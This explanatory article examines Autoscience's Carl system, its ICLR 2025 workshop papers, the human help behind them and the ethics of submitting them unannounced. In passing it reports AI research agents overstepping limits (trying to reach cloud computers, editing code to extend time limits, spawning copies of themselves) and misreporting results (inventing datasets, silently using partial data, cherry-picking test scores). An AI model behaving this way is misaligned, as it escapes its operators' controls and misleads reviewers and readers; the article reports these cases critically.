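# Autoscience's Carl system and its AI-generated papers at ICLR 2025 workshops

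## Autoscience, Carl and the announcements of 2025

Carl is an AI system that carries out research in machine learning, in which programs learn from data. The American start-up Autoscience Institute built it from several large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to propose hypotheses, test them in experiments and write papers on the results. In March 2025 the company announced that papers by Carl had passed peer review at workshops of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that met in Singapore that April. It presented Carl as the first AI system to do this. The reviewers did not know that an AI system had written the papers, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), and Autoscience had not told ICLR beforehand. Academics objected within weeks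 of the announcement.

### From coursework to company

Autoscience was founded in 2024 and had a staff of six, according to *Autoscience Institute*, its company profile on the technology jobs site Built In SF. Its founder and chief executive, Eliot Cowan, had worked on machine learning projects at MIT and at X, the speculative technology division of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Carl began as a way for Cowan to get through his own coursework. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, tells the story largely in Cowan's words. He had several final projects due for machine learning seminars, and the work "felt quite systematic and repetitive". So he wrote software to test how well an agent (a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself) could think of an idea, read the relevant research, implement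 the idea and write the paper. It did surprisingly well and sped up one of the projects considerably. From this modest result, which rests on his word, he drew the much larger conclusion that AI systems were very close to automating AI research.

The company says it aims to do ten years of AI research in one. Cowan told Buntz that he wanted "full autonomy, without human intervention", and after that perhaps hundreds of thousands of automated researchers building on one another's work. A six-person company with this goal needs outside evidence that its system does real research. Cowan said he sought peer review because it "builds credibility" for automated researchers as it does for human ones, and he also called it a contribution to the scientific community. How much credibility Carl gained depends on how its papers were reviewed.

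### How a workshop paper gets accepted

ICLR has a main conference, where researchers present full-length papers, followed by workshops. Each workshop is a one-day meeting on a single topic, with its own organisers and reviewers and a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes the format as an informal venue for discussing "works in progress and future directions". In 2025 the workshops took place on 27 and 28 April. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by the five workshop chairs (Sui, Alquier and colleagues), reports that the chairs received 122 proposals and accepted 40, the number that the available rooms allowed. The organisers of those 40 expected about 3,685 submissions in total, or roughly 92 per workshop.

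The chairs chose the workshops but left the choice of papers to each workshop's organisers, subject to some common rules. *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, by Dieng, Oala and colleagues, required organisers to notify authors by 5 March 2025 and, at a minimum, not to assess submissions from their own organisation. Within such rules, a small group of specialists decides which papers each workshop accepts, and acceptance often does not amount to formal publication. Re-Align, an ICLR 2025 workshop on how artificial and biological systems represent the world, posted accepted papers on its website in a "non-archival" format and welcomed work under review elsewhere.

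Carl's first accepted papers were in a category below the ordinary workshop paper. AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) places them in "the Tiny Papers track" at ICLR. The conference launched that track in 2023 to bring in under-represented and non-traditional researchers. ICLR's *Tiny Papers Strike Back* describes the original format as at most two pages of main content, for early results and pilot ideas.

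By 2025, however, ICLR had no single Tiny Papers track. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*, each workshop would run its own track for tiny or short papers, and page limits and evaluation criteria could differ between workshops. A paper accepted "in the Tiny Papers track at ICLR" had therefore been accepted by a particular workshop under that workshop's rules. Neither AI News nor Buntz names the workshops that accepted Carl's papers. The chairs wanted these tracks to favour what Dieng and colleagues call "less-than-full-conference papers", such as a test of a simple unpublished idea or a follow-up experiment on somebody else's paper.

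The Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution (ICLR-HAIC) published unusually detailed rules for its *Tiny Papers Track*, which give a fair idea of what such papers were expected to be. It limited the main text to two pages and warned that reviewers would not read further. Reviewers were to check whether the paper discussed the relevant literature, communicated its findings clearly, justified its conclusions, fitted one of the workshop's types of tiny paper, gave enough detail to reproduce the findings, and met basic requirements such as formatting and ICLR's code of conduct. A paper that met the criteria received the middle of five ratings, "Clear, Correct, and Reproducible", and only the two higher ratings called for any promise of impact on the field. The workshop also required the first or last author to identify as a member of an under-represented group, which it defined to include anyone who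 had never submitted to such a conference. It is unknown whether Carl's workshops had a similar rule, but ICLR had clearly designed the format with human newcomers in mind.

Authors upload a paper without their names to OpenReview, the website that ICLR workshops use for submissions, and the organisers assign reviewers. The review is double-blind, which ICLR-HAIC's *Call for Papers* explains as meaning that reviewers and authors cannot see each other's identities. Each reviewer writes an assessment, usually with a rating. An organiser or senior reviewer then weighs the reviews against one another and writes a summary judgement, called a meta-review, on which the decision to accept or reject is based. Re-Align scheduled less than four weeks for this process, with submissions closing on 5 February 2025, reviews due by 21 February and decisions on 3 March.

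Double-blind review is meant to keep an author's reputation from influencing the judgement. Because every submission is anonymous, the missing name on Carl's papers gave reviewers no hint that the author was a machine. But the rule restricts only what authors and reviewers can learn about each other's identity. A company can still tell a workshop's organisers, before review starts, that an AI system wrote some of the papers.

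### The sequence of events

Autoscience presented its case in a post titled "Meet Carl" and in a technical report. The dates below come from the press accounts and ICLR's calendar.

- Early February 2025: ICLR's suggested date for workshop submissions was 3 February, so Carl's first papers probably went in at about this time.
- 3 March 2025: AI News reported the unveiling of Carl and the Tiny Papers acceptances. The same article said that Autoscience had withdrawn the papers from the ICLR workshops while the field worked out rules for such submissions, and that it intended to propose a workshop for AI-generated research at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference.
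- 5 March 2025: this was ICLR's deadline for workshops to post the titles and authors of accepted papers.
- 19 March 2025: academics publicly criticised AI companies, Autoscience among them, for the way they had used the workshops' peer review.
- 26 April 2025: Buntz reported a further acceptance, this time of a full-length workshop paper, which Autoscience said had needed only minor human edits.
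- 27 and 28 April 2025: the workshops met in Singapore.

Two other companies made similar announcements in the same weeks. The Japanese company Sakana AI had submitted papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to an ICLR 2025 workshop. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* states that the company had the full cooperation of ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from a university ethics board. Like Autoscience, the start-up Intology had sent papers by its system, Zochi, to ICLR 2025 workshops without notifying ICLR beforehand.

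Re-Align and ICLR-HAIC had both set 3 March as the date for notifying authors of the result, and AI News published its report that day. Unless Carl's workshops decided well ahead of the others, the acceptance, the announcement and the withdrawal all fell within a few days. The withdrawal came more than two weeks before the criticism of 19 March, so that criticism cannot have prompted it.

It is less clear when the April paper was accepted. Buntz describes it as later work by an improved version of Carl, building on an idea from the first submissions. Yet the chairs had told organisers that the 5 March deadline for notifying authors would not move. Either a workshop accepted the paper by then and Autoscience waited seven weeks to announce it, or the workshop decided outside ICLR's schedule. The paper appears on ICLR's website as *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*,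 which suggests that the March withdrawal did not include it.

### What Autoscience claimed

Buntz quotes a description of Carl as the "first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research". In the same article, Cowan qualified the claim to be first with "to my knowledge", but he went further in describing what had passed review as "legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research", from the hypothesis to the manuscript.

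The company has varied the phrase since. Its profile on Built In SF credits Carl as the first AI agent to "autonomously create peer reviewed literature", which adds a claim about independence that the original wording only implies. In a March 2026 press release, Autoscience used the wording "the first AI system to produce a peer-reviewed scientific research paper" and added in brackets that the venue was an ICLR 2025 workshop. The release announced a $14 million seed round led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and it used the ICLR result to introduce the company. R&D World, reporting on the same round, attributed the claim to Autoscience, describing it as "what the company calls" a first. By then Autoscience was also selling a commercial product, Mira, which applies research ideas to customers' own machine learning models. The claim about Carl has therefore had some commercial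 value, and its exact meaning matters to people beyond the workshop organisers.

The claim has three parts that need to be tested separately. One is that an AI system produced the research. People at Autoscience told Carl whether to continue or stop at certain stages and corrected its citations, among other things, and whether "produce" is still the right verb depends on how much those steps contributed. The word "first" also depends on what "produce" means. Carl's papers qualify only if the word allows for some human help, and if it allows for a good deal, earlier papers that researchers wrote with heavy use of AI could be first instead.

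Another claim is that the research was accepted after peer review. Workshops did accept papers by Carl, and Autoscience stressed to Buntz that the papers had gone through meta-review as well as individual reviews. But the phrase "academically peer-reviewed research" covers everything from a two-page tiny paper to a long journal article, and most readers outside the field will not think of the two-page paper first.

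Autoscience does not state the last notion, that the papers were properly submitted, but its claim depends on it. Cowan wanted peer review for the credibility it confers. Reviewers, who are usually unpaid, give their time on the understanding that they are helping colleagues and their field, not testing a company's product. Unlike Sakana, Autoscience did not get agreement in advance to use their verdicts as such a test.

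## What Carl did and what people did

Most public information about how Carl works comes from Autoscience, through press reports and interviews. AI News divides the work into three stages: forming a hypothesis from the literature, coding and running experiments, and writing the paper. People stepped in at several points. The full-length paper that Autoscience announced in April 2025 is the easiest to trace through these stages, because its abstract is public and the company has described how much people edited it.

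### One paper, stage by stage

*Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* is about how language models refuse some user requests. Carl investigated whether a refusal depends on surface cues or on something deeper that has already formed inside the model by the time it begins to answer.

Buntz reports that the paper built on an idea from Carl's earlier workshop submissions, but doesn't say whether Carl or someone at the company decided to pursue it. Cowan told him that people are still better than language models at planning over long stretches of work, and that combining "human long-term strategy" with a model's ability to process literature was a first step towards real progress. Cowan seems to have had in mind decisions such as returning to an earlier result and expanding it into a longer paper.

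Staff gave Carl a "continue" or "stop" signal at certain stages of a project. According to AI News, this saved computing resources and did not influence the specifics of the research. The article does not identify the stages or give the number of projects staff stopped.

Autoscience staff also copied and pasted text between programs by hand, because Carl sometimes relied on new OpenAI models before they had an API (an interface that lets one program use another). These models included Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The copying is clerical work as long as the person passes on everything unchanged, and the company expected to automate it once the APIs became available.

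In the second stage, Carl tested its idea on a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally. It trained a probe, here a simple statistical classifier, on the hidden states at the first token (a word or part of a word) of the model's reply to predict whether the model would refuse. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not be using it. Carl therefore also altered the hidden states to see whether the model's decision changed, and the abstract reports that it did.

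Autoscience credits Carl with the code and the figures, but the company limited what Carl could access. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience's models very commonly try to connect to cloud computers or collect their own data, and that the company had "completely blocked off" Carl's ability to do so for these experiments.

Such a block is well justified. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe similar behaviour in The AI Scientist, the rival system they built with Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit, and in one run it started copies of itself uncontrollably. The researchers recommend strictly isolating such systems and restricting their internet access. The block limited the studies Carl could attempt but added nothing to the content of its papers, so it hardly weakens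 the claim that Carl produced them.

In the third stage, Carl wrote the manuscript, and staff corrected the citations and formatting by hand. AI News says Carl cites academic work accurately, which seems inconsistent with staff having to correct its citations. For the full-length paper, Autoscience told Buntz that it had made only minor edits, all to citations and formatting. That statement covers only edits, so people may also have given signals or pasted in output from other models, unless the improved version of Carl no longer needed this.

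The team gave Carl's first paper more help, refining the language and helping to write the related-work section. Such a section compares a paper with earlier research to show what is new, which takes some knowledge of the field. It can also affect the verdict, since ICLR-HAIC's criteria for tiny papers included coverage of the literature. Autoscience says updates to Carl made this help unnecessary for the later submissions.

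### The checks before submission

AI News also lists the checks Autoscience made before submitting anything. The team reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments, searched for earlier publications of the same ideas, and checked for plagiarism and faulty citations. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, among others, then verified the work at a hackathon.

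The code review is probably the most important of these checks, because workshop reviewers typically judge the finished paper and not the code behind it. Yamada and colleagues examined the code for the one paper by The AI Scientist that scored above its workshop's threshold. About 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, an overlap that can make a model look better than it is. The reviewers' favourable scores did not reflect this problem.

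In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues reported worse problems in The AI Scientist-v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory. According to Undark, both systems sometimes seemed to invent a dataset, analyze it and then claim in the paper to have used the original data. The study did not test Carl, but Carl is the same general type of system, and a company that submits such a system's papers without reading the code takes a considerable risk. If Autoscience did read every line, it was more careful than most human co-authors are.

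People outside the company can confirm very little of this. Where Carl's text is public, they can search for earlier versions of an idea or for copied passages. They would need the code and data to repeat the experiments, and also the logs of Carl's work to confirm that it wrote the code. Yamada and colleagues point out that Carl itself is not openly available.

AI News calls the hackathon independent, but its article names only universities, not participants, and doesn't explain who chose the material or what the researchers reran. It also doesn't report what any of the checks found. Without those findings, readers can't tell whether the team contributed to the research by correcting bugs or left the paper as Carl wrote it.

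Shah has proposed that journals and conferences audit the logs and code of AI-generated research to catch methodological flaws. Complete logs would also show which steps people took.

### Who wrote the related work?

Autoscience and the team behind The AI Scientist disagree about how much of Carl's papers people wrote. According to AI News, Autoscience says people helped with related work and language only in the first paper. Yamada and colleagues say people wrote the related work and edited several sections of Carl's papers. They conclude that Carl was less automated than their own system. They add that, because Carl is not open to inspection, it is hard to judge how often people intervened in other ways.

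Both sides have an interest in how much people contributed to Carl's papers. Several of Yamada's co-authors work for or advise Sakana AI, and their paper presents The AI Scientist as the first system to get a fully AI-generated paper through peer review. If people contributed nothing of substance to Carl's papers, that claim is in doubt. Autoscience has investors and customers to persuade.

The rivals' evidence is Autoscience's own description of its work. Yamada and colleagues cite the company for the passage and do not report inspecting Carl's drafts. Sakana AI had made the same argument in a footnote to its March 2025 announcement, which does not name Carl but clearly refers to it. The footnote quotes three phrases as admissions that people needed to write the "related works section", "polish the final language", and "manually edit the ..." (LaTeX is the typesetting system that most machine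 learning researchers use).

Only the last of the three quotations mentions papers in the plural, and it concerns citations and formatting, which Autoscience openly describes as a manual step. The other two are too short to show whether the original sentences referred to one paper or to all of them. AI News reports that the team helped with a section of only one paper, which fits all three quotations. Yamada and colleagues therefore seem to have extended to several papers what Autoscience had admitted about one, unless they count corrected references as edited sections. A smaller difference is that AI News says the team helped to "craft" the section, while Yamada and colleagues say people wrote it.

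This makes Autoscience's version more likely, though it is still only the company's claim. Undark's statement that Carl wrote the papers "with varying levels of human input" is compatible with both accounts. Comparing Carl's unedited drafts with the submitted manuscripts would show which account is correct.

The dispute also matters less than both sides' interest in it suggests. Workshops accepted three of Carl's first four submissions. If Autoscience is right, at least two of those three had no human help with the related work or the language, even leaving out the first paper. If its rivals are right, people helped write the prose of several papers, and Autoscience could claim only the hypotheses and experiments as Carl's own.

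### Which kinds of help count against autonomy

Editing counts most directly because it changes what reviewers read, though how much it counts depends on the edit. Even correcting a reference can matter, because citations are a known weakness of these systems. Sakana AI found that a paper by The AI Scientist credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to its inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. That paper still scored above the threshold, so correcting Carl's references may not have changed any decision, but it did hide from readers how often Carl gets them wrong. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) argues for this reason that evaluators need the raw, unedited output to understand the limits of such systems.

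Researchers have not agreed on how much human editing makes an AI paper a human one. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) used its system to automate parts of a project on training neural networks, and its researchers then thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript. When the conference ALIFE 2026 accepted the paper, they described it as "produced by human researchers using The Agentic Scientist as a tool". Autoscience also verified and edited Carl's papers, apparently less heavily, and called them AI-produced. Carl seems to have done a larger share of the research, which justifies some difference in the label, but part of the difference is a choice of words.

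Steering is harder to judge. A "stop" signal that sends Carl back to try another approach shapes the research, while one that ends a project for good does not change the content of the surviving papers. AI News does not specify which kind Autoscience used. Even if the signals only ended projects, someone judged whether a line of work deserved more computing time, which is part of a researcher's job. In the AI Scientist, a language model makes some of these decisions by comparing the results at the end of each experimental stage and picking the one to develop further.

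Sakana AI also steered its system. For one of its three submissions, it picked real-world datasets and rewrote the instructions to favour fields such as finance and agriculture. It also says that it encouraged the system to repeat the experiments selected for its papers. A supervisor gives a doctoral student similar guidance without becoming the author of the thesis. By Autoscience's account, then, "produce" fairly describes what Carl did for its later papers. But Cowan's phrase "end-to-end" is too strong if it means that nobody intervened between the hypothesis and the manuscript.

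Human researchers check one another's work too, so checking Carl's work does not by itself make Carl less of an author. It does count against the "full autonomy" Cowan wants. If the company must read every line of code before it can trust a paper, the number of reliable papers depends on how much code its staff can read.

Autoscience has disclosed least about how the submissions were selected. Yamada and colleagues chose their three submissions from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 complete drafts. The paper that scored above the threshold was one of 24 drafts on its subject. They argue that this filtering did not make the papers less autonomous, because without it the system would still have written the same three papers, plus many worse ones, at greater cost.

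The argument holds for the authorship of a single paper but not for the reliability of the system, because people picked out the good drafts. A system that writes one acceptable paper in ten tries can still have a high acceptance rate if its owners submit only the acceptable ones.

Carl's first submissions may have gone through a similar filter. Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. A year later, in an interview for *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026), he described running 100 systems on one goal and "taking the best of the results that come out". This later practice may not apply to the February 2025 papers. If staff already could not read everything then, software may have done some of the sorting, and the system would deserve part of the credit for the selection.

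AI News, Buntz and Undark do not report how many papers Autoscience chose its four from. Three acceptances would suggest a fairly dependable system if Carl had written only those four, but if it had written a hundred, the result would reflect the judgement of the person or system that picked them just as much.

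## What the workshop acceptances show

Autoscience submitted four of Carl's papers to ICLR 2025 workshops, which accepted three. Buntz and Undark both report this count. Sakana AI treats the acceptances as genuine, though it would gain from disputing them. The full-length paper came later, and Buntz does not say whether Autoscience submitted others that were rejected, so Carl's overall acceptance rate is unknown.

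The claim that Carl's research was accepted after peer review is literally true, but it is less clear what the acceptances show about the quality of the research. Reviewers seem to have liked the early papers less than "accepted" suggests, and a reviewer who sees only a finished paper can miss serious faults.

### The probe and its 93.1%

The probe in the full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, is a logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. It predicts a refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the reply. That hidden state is a long list of numbers, and the regression learns a weight for each of them. To judge a new request, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

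P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the set of weights and b is the constant. A probability above one half usually counts as a prediction of refusal. Carl tested the probe on examples it had kept out of training, and 93.1% of the predictions were correct.

That accuracy means little without the share of refusals in the test set, which the abstract does not give. If the model refused 90% of the test requests, a rule that always predicts "refusal" would be right 90% of the time. The table shows how much the probe improves on such a rule in different cases.

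| Share of refusals in the test set | Accuracy of always predicting "refusal" | Share of that rule's errors the probe removes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 93.1% | 93.1% | none |

The same is true if refusals are rare and the rule always predicts an answer. Carl's result would be strong if refusals and answers were evenly split, but it could be worthless if the split were very uneven.

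Yamada and colleagues, who built a rival to Carl, ran into this problem with their automated reviewer, which predicts whether ICLR will accept a paper. On papers from 2017 to 2024 it was right 65% of the time, the same as a rule that rejects everything. They therefore also reported balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight. By that measure the reviewer scored 69% and the rule 50%. A balanced figure for Carl's probe would show whether it does better than a rule that always gives the same answer.

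Carl's experiment altering the hidden states is better evidence that they matter, because it does not depend on the mix of requests in the same way. According to the abstract, the changes could "decisively flip model decisions". The abstract gives no success rate and no indication of whether the altered model still produced sensible answers.

The abstract's phrase "at the very first assistant token" also leaves it unclear whether Carl read the hidden state before or after the model generated its first word. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", so if the reading came afterwards, the probe may partly have detected that word, which is the kind of surface cue the paper was meant to distinguish from deeper signals. A reading taken beforehand would be more interesting. Despite these limitations, the paper addresses a reasonable question with a suitable method, which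 is roughly what a workshop paper should do.

### Carl's record against The AI Scientist-v2's

Sakana AI submitted three papers to one ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which focuses on the limits of deep learning and welcomes negative results. One paper, which reported that a method meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts did not help, scored just above the threshold. Its three reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33. *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review at top AI conference* (Buntz, 2025) reports a threshold of 6. The score put the paper in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana AI's team also reviewed all three papers and judged none good enough for the main conference.

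Autoscience argued to Buntz that Carl had done better. It said that three of Carl's four papers had been accepted, against one of three, and that Carl's papers had passed meta-review and gone to standard workshops rather than a niche venue for negative results.

The difference in acceptance rates is much too small to justify ranking the systems. The companies submitted seven papers between them, and four succeeded. If both systems were equally good, any four of the seven would be equally likely to succeed. There are 35 ways to pick four papers from seven. Twelve include exactly three of Carl's papers, and one includes all four, so a split at least as favourable to Carl as the real one would come up by chance 13 times in 35, or 37% of the time. Even if all four of Carl's papers had succeeded, against one of Sakana's three, that split would come up by chance one time in seven.

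Sakana AI wanted to know whether The AI Scientist-v2 could produce at least one paper that survived review, and left measuring its success rate for later work (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). People chose which of its papers to submit, so its acceptance rate partly reflects human selection, and the same may be true of Carl's. Sakana's reviewers at the ICBINB workshop also knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, which could have made them more suspicious, while Carl's reviewers had no such warning.

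Comparing Carl with an ordinary author is more useful. The acceptance rates of Carl's workshops are not known, but ICBINB's 70% can be used as an example. An author whose papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance will get at least three of four accepted about 65% of the time. Yamada and colleagues put typical workshop rates at 60% to 80%, which would make the chance 48% to 82%. Three out of four is therefore about what one would expect from a typical human participant. That was an achievement for an AI system in early 2025, but it does not suggest that Carl was better than the people it competed with. The AI Scientist-v2's result was somewhat weaker by the same measure, since an author with a 70% chance per paper gets one or none of three accepted only about 22% of the time.

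These calculations treat each decision as independent and cannot account for how much individual verdicts vary. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In the figures that Yamada and colleagues reproduce, one committee accepted 206 of these papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those 206. Workshops are less selective, so their reviewers may agree more often, but verdicts on a few papers are still weak evidence about any author.

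Autoscience's point about the meta-review is stronger. ICBINB's organisers knew that Sakana AI would withdraw its paper and never gave it a meta-review. Sakana AI concedes that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage. The organisers later said they would very likely have accepted it, so the missing step probably did not affect the outcome. Still, Carl's papers received a final acceptance, unlike the paper from The AI Scientist-v2.

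The argument about venues is weaker. ICBINB welcomes negative results, which suits a system whose ideas often fail, because a failed experiment can still make a good submission. But it was a regular ICLR workshop, and its reviewers still had to find the failure informative. Carl's first three acceptances came from the Tiny Papers track, which ICLR had created for researchers who might lack the resources to write a full paper. Only the later full-length paper gives Autoscience much support on this point.

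### Accepted against the reviewers' advice

Sakana AI argues in a footnote to its announcement that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than most workshop tracks. It adds that, according to Autoscience's own technical report, reviewers on average recommended rejecting Carl's papers. The organisers, who aimed to be inclusive, accepted them anyway.

If this is right, Undark's statement that the people involved in the review found the papers good enough is true of the organisers who made the decisions, but not of the average reviewer. Sakana AI is a competitor, but it attributes the point to Autoscience's own report, so it probably did not invent it. It is less clear which papers the point covers. The footnote says that the submitted papers received a rejection recommendation "on average", which could mean the average across all of them, including the one that failed. A year later,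 Yamada and colleagues wrote that each of Carl's papers had received one. Neither text discusses the full-length paper, so the criticism may not apply to it.

A paper can be accepted despite such reviews because the organisers do not simply add up the scores. Suppose a paper receives ratings of 7, 6 and 3 at a workshop with a threshold of 6. Its average of 5.3 is below the threshold, but reviewers also state how confident they are. If the reviewer who gave the 3 admits to having understood little of the paper, an organiser can reasonably trust the other two. Low confidence is not unusual. One of the reviewers who gave The AI Scientist-v2's paper a 6 chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

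Reviewers may also apply the wrong standard. Many of them review for main conferences, and someone using that standard will mark down a two-page paper that meets all of its track's requirements. Changing the standard also changed the results of the automated reviewer built by Yamada and colleagues. With its usual instructions, written for a leading conference, it rated all three of Sakana's workshop papers below the bar for acceptance. When the researchers adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it rated one of the three above the bar, the same paper that the human reviewers had favoured.

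An inclusive track gives organisers a further reason to overrule reviewers. The Tiny Papers Track of the workshop on human-AI coevolution aimed to create "approachable avenues for beginners". Its organisers may therefore accept a flawed paper because its author would benefit from presenting it and hearing comments. That reason does not apply when the author is a program, but organisers who did not know Carl was one may have given it some of the leniency they intended for newcomers. The decisions alone do not show whether this happened.

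The reviews could help, and some are public. Sakana AI refers readers to the reviews that Autoscience published for Carl's "Paper 1 and Paper 2". Autoscience deserves credit for publishing them, especially if they were unfavourable. Neither Sakana AI nor Buntz mentions published reviews for the other accepted tiny paper, the rejected submission or the full-length paper. Reviews of the full-length paper matter most, because favourable ones would answer much of Sakana AI's criticism.

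Sakana AI and Autoscience also define passing peer review differently. Sakana means that the reviewers' average score was above the workshop's acceptance threshold, a standard its own paper met and Carl's early papers apparently did not. Autoscience means that the workshop decided to accept the paper. Carl's papers were accepted, while Sakana's never reached a decision. Autoscience's definition is the usual one, since human authors call a paper accepted because of the decision and seldom mention their scores. But the scores are better evidence of what specialists thought of the research.

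### What reviewers can miss

Even good scores would not show that the results were correct. The favoured paper by The AI Scientist-v2, for example, had overlapping training and test data. In their technical report, Yamada and colleagues also found a caption that misdescribed its figure, and a chart in which one type of network clearly beat another, contrary to the text. A careful reader could have spotted both errors without the code, but neither of the two reviews they reprint mentions them.

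Other faults can't be detected by reading the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Shah and his colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory for such faults. They invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes, so that the task could not have been in any language model's training data. Then they secretly changed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so any score well above that would be suspicious.

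In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score above this ceiling, including three scores of 100%. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data, but it had often used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. A reviewer who did not know about the altered labels would have seen an excellent result.

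Another experiment examined how the systems choose which results to report. Researchers are supposed to use a test set once, to measure a finished method. If a system tries several methods and reports whichever does best on the test set, the winning score is partly luck. Shah's team gave each system five candidate projects, ranked by their results on the training and validation data (the data for building and tuning a method). When the lowest-ranked candidate also had a poor test score, The AI Scientist-v2 never picked it and Agent Laboratory picked it 1% of the time. When the researchers reversed the test scores so that this candidate had the best one, The AI Scientist-v2 picked it 49% of the time and Agent Laboratory 10%.

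The team then tested whether an outsider could detect such faults. They gave a language model a set of papers, half of which had a given fault, and asked it to identify them. With the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of the system's work, which Shah wants journals and conferences to audit. Because the test used a language model and the researchers had planted some of the faults, the figures do not measure how well human reviewers would do. They do suggest that papers often lack the evidence any reader would need to detect these faults.

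The study did not test Carl. It lists Carl among the systems that rely on people to verify their output at three checkpoints. Autoscience says that its staff read all the code, so they may well have caught faults of this kind, but the workshop reviewers could not have known whether any remained. For example, a language model has a hidden state at each layer, and anyone who builds a probe has to choose one. If Carl tried several layers and reported the one that did best on the test set, the 93.1% is somewhat too high, and the reviewers could not have detected this from the number.

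Carl's acceptances were a respectable result for early 2025, but another AI system soon achieved a stronger one. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports that a paper Intology's Zochi produced with human help passed peer review at the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for research on language processing.

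## Whether the papers should have been submitted without notice

Autoscience told the public about Carl's papers only after workshops had accepted them. On 19 March 2025, ICLR confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that neither Autoscience nor Intology had informed it beforehand. Neither company hid its system's role for long, so the dispute is about whom they should have told and when.

Autoscience could have told the organisers, the reviewers or the eventual readers that the papers were AI-generated. Organisers need to know before review begins to be able to refuse a paper or set conditions, and reviewers need to know by then to be able to decline to review it. Readers lose little if they learn of a paper's origin when it is published.

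ICLR's statement doesn't rule out that Autoscience spoke privately to the organisers of a particular workshop. But neither AI News nor Buntz mentions such a conversation, and the company would have had an obvious reason to bring it up once the criticism began.

### How Sakana AI asked first

Sakana AI got permission from ICLR's leadership, the organisers of the ICBINB workshop and the University of British Columbia's institutional review board, a committee that vets research involving people. Sakana AI says it settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. Everyone agreed in advance that the papers would be withdrawn after review and kept off OpenReview's public forum.

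The organisers warned reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, without saying which. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Sakana's technical report, adds that reviewers could opt out of handling such papers. Sakana later asked the three reviewers of its successful paper for permission to reprint their reviews. Two agreed and the third did not reply, so the report includes only two of the reviews.

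| Who | Carl's first papers | The AI Scientist-v2's papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR's leadership | Not told before review | Agreed before submission |
| Workshop organisers | No known notice before review | Agreed before submission |
| Reviewers | Did not know | Knew that some papers might be AI-generated, and could opt out |
| The public | Told after acceptance | Told after review |

Sakana's procedure had flaws. The same technical report states that reviewers learned of the experiment "only after peer review", which seems to contradict the advance warning. They probably knew beforehand that AI papers might be in the pool and heard the details later. An opt-out is also a weak form of consent, because a reviewer who skims the instructions takes part by default. The warning also posed a risk to the people who submitted the other 40 papers, since a reviewer looking for machine writing may be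 unfairly suspicious of a human's paper.

Still, asking gave organisers a chance to refuse, and at least one did. Sakana had also approached Ashwinee Panda, who was organising another ICLR workshop, and Panda said no. Sakana submitted only to ICBINB. Autoscience submitted without notice, so organisers who shared Panda's view had no chance to refuse.

### Reviewers as test subjects

Panda and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, objected that the companies had used unpaid reviewers, without their consent, to evaluate AI systems. The argument is that the reviewers' verdicts served as a test of Carl, and that people should be asked before their judgement is used that way.

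The last premise is the least disputed. Undark reports that the reviewers did not know what Carl was, and Autoscience has not claimed otherwise in its interviews with Undark or Buntz.

A defender of Autoscience could deny the first premise. The reviewers had volunteered to judge anonymous papers and did so, and nobody measured the reviewers themselves. But Cowan told Buntz that the acceptances were "a demonstration that this kind of automated research is possible", so the reviewers' verdicts were his evidence. The University of British Columbia's board also reviewed and approved Sakana's very similar exercise, which suggests that a university would treat such an exercise as research involving people.

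Cowan told Undark that the standards built into Carl include not using human subjects. That may well be true of the experiments Carl runs on language models, but it doesn't cover the company's decision to send the resulting papers to people who didn't know they were assessing an AI system.

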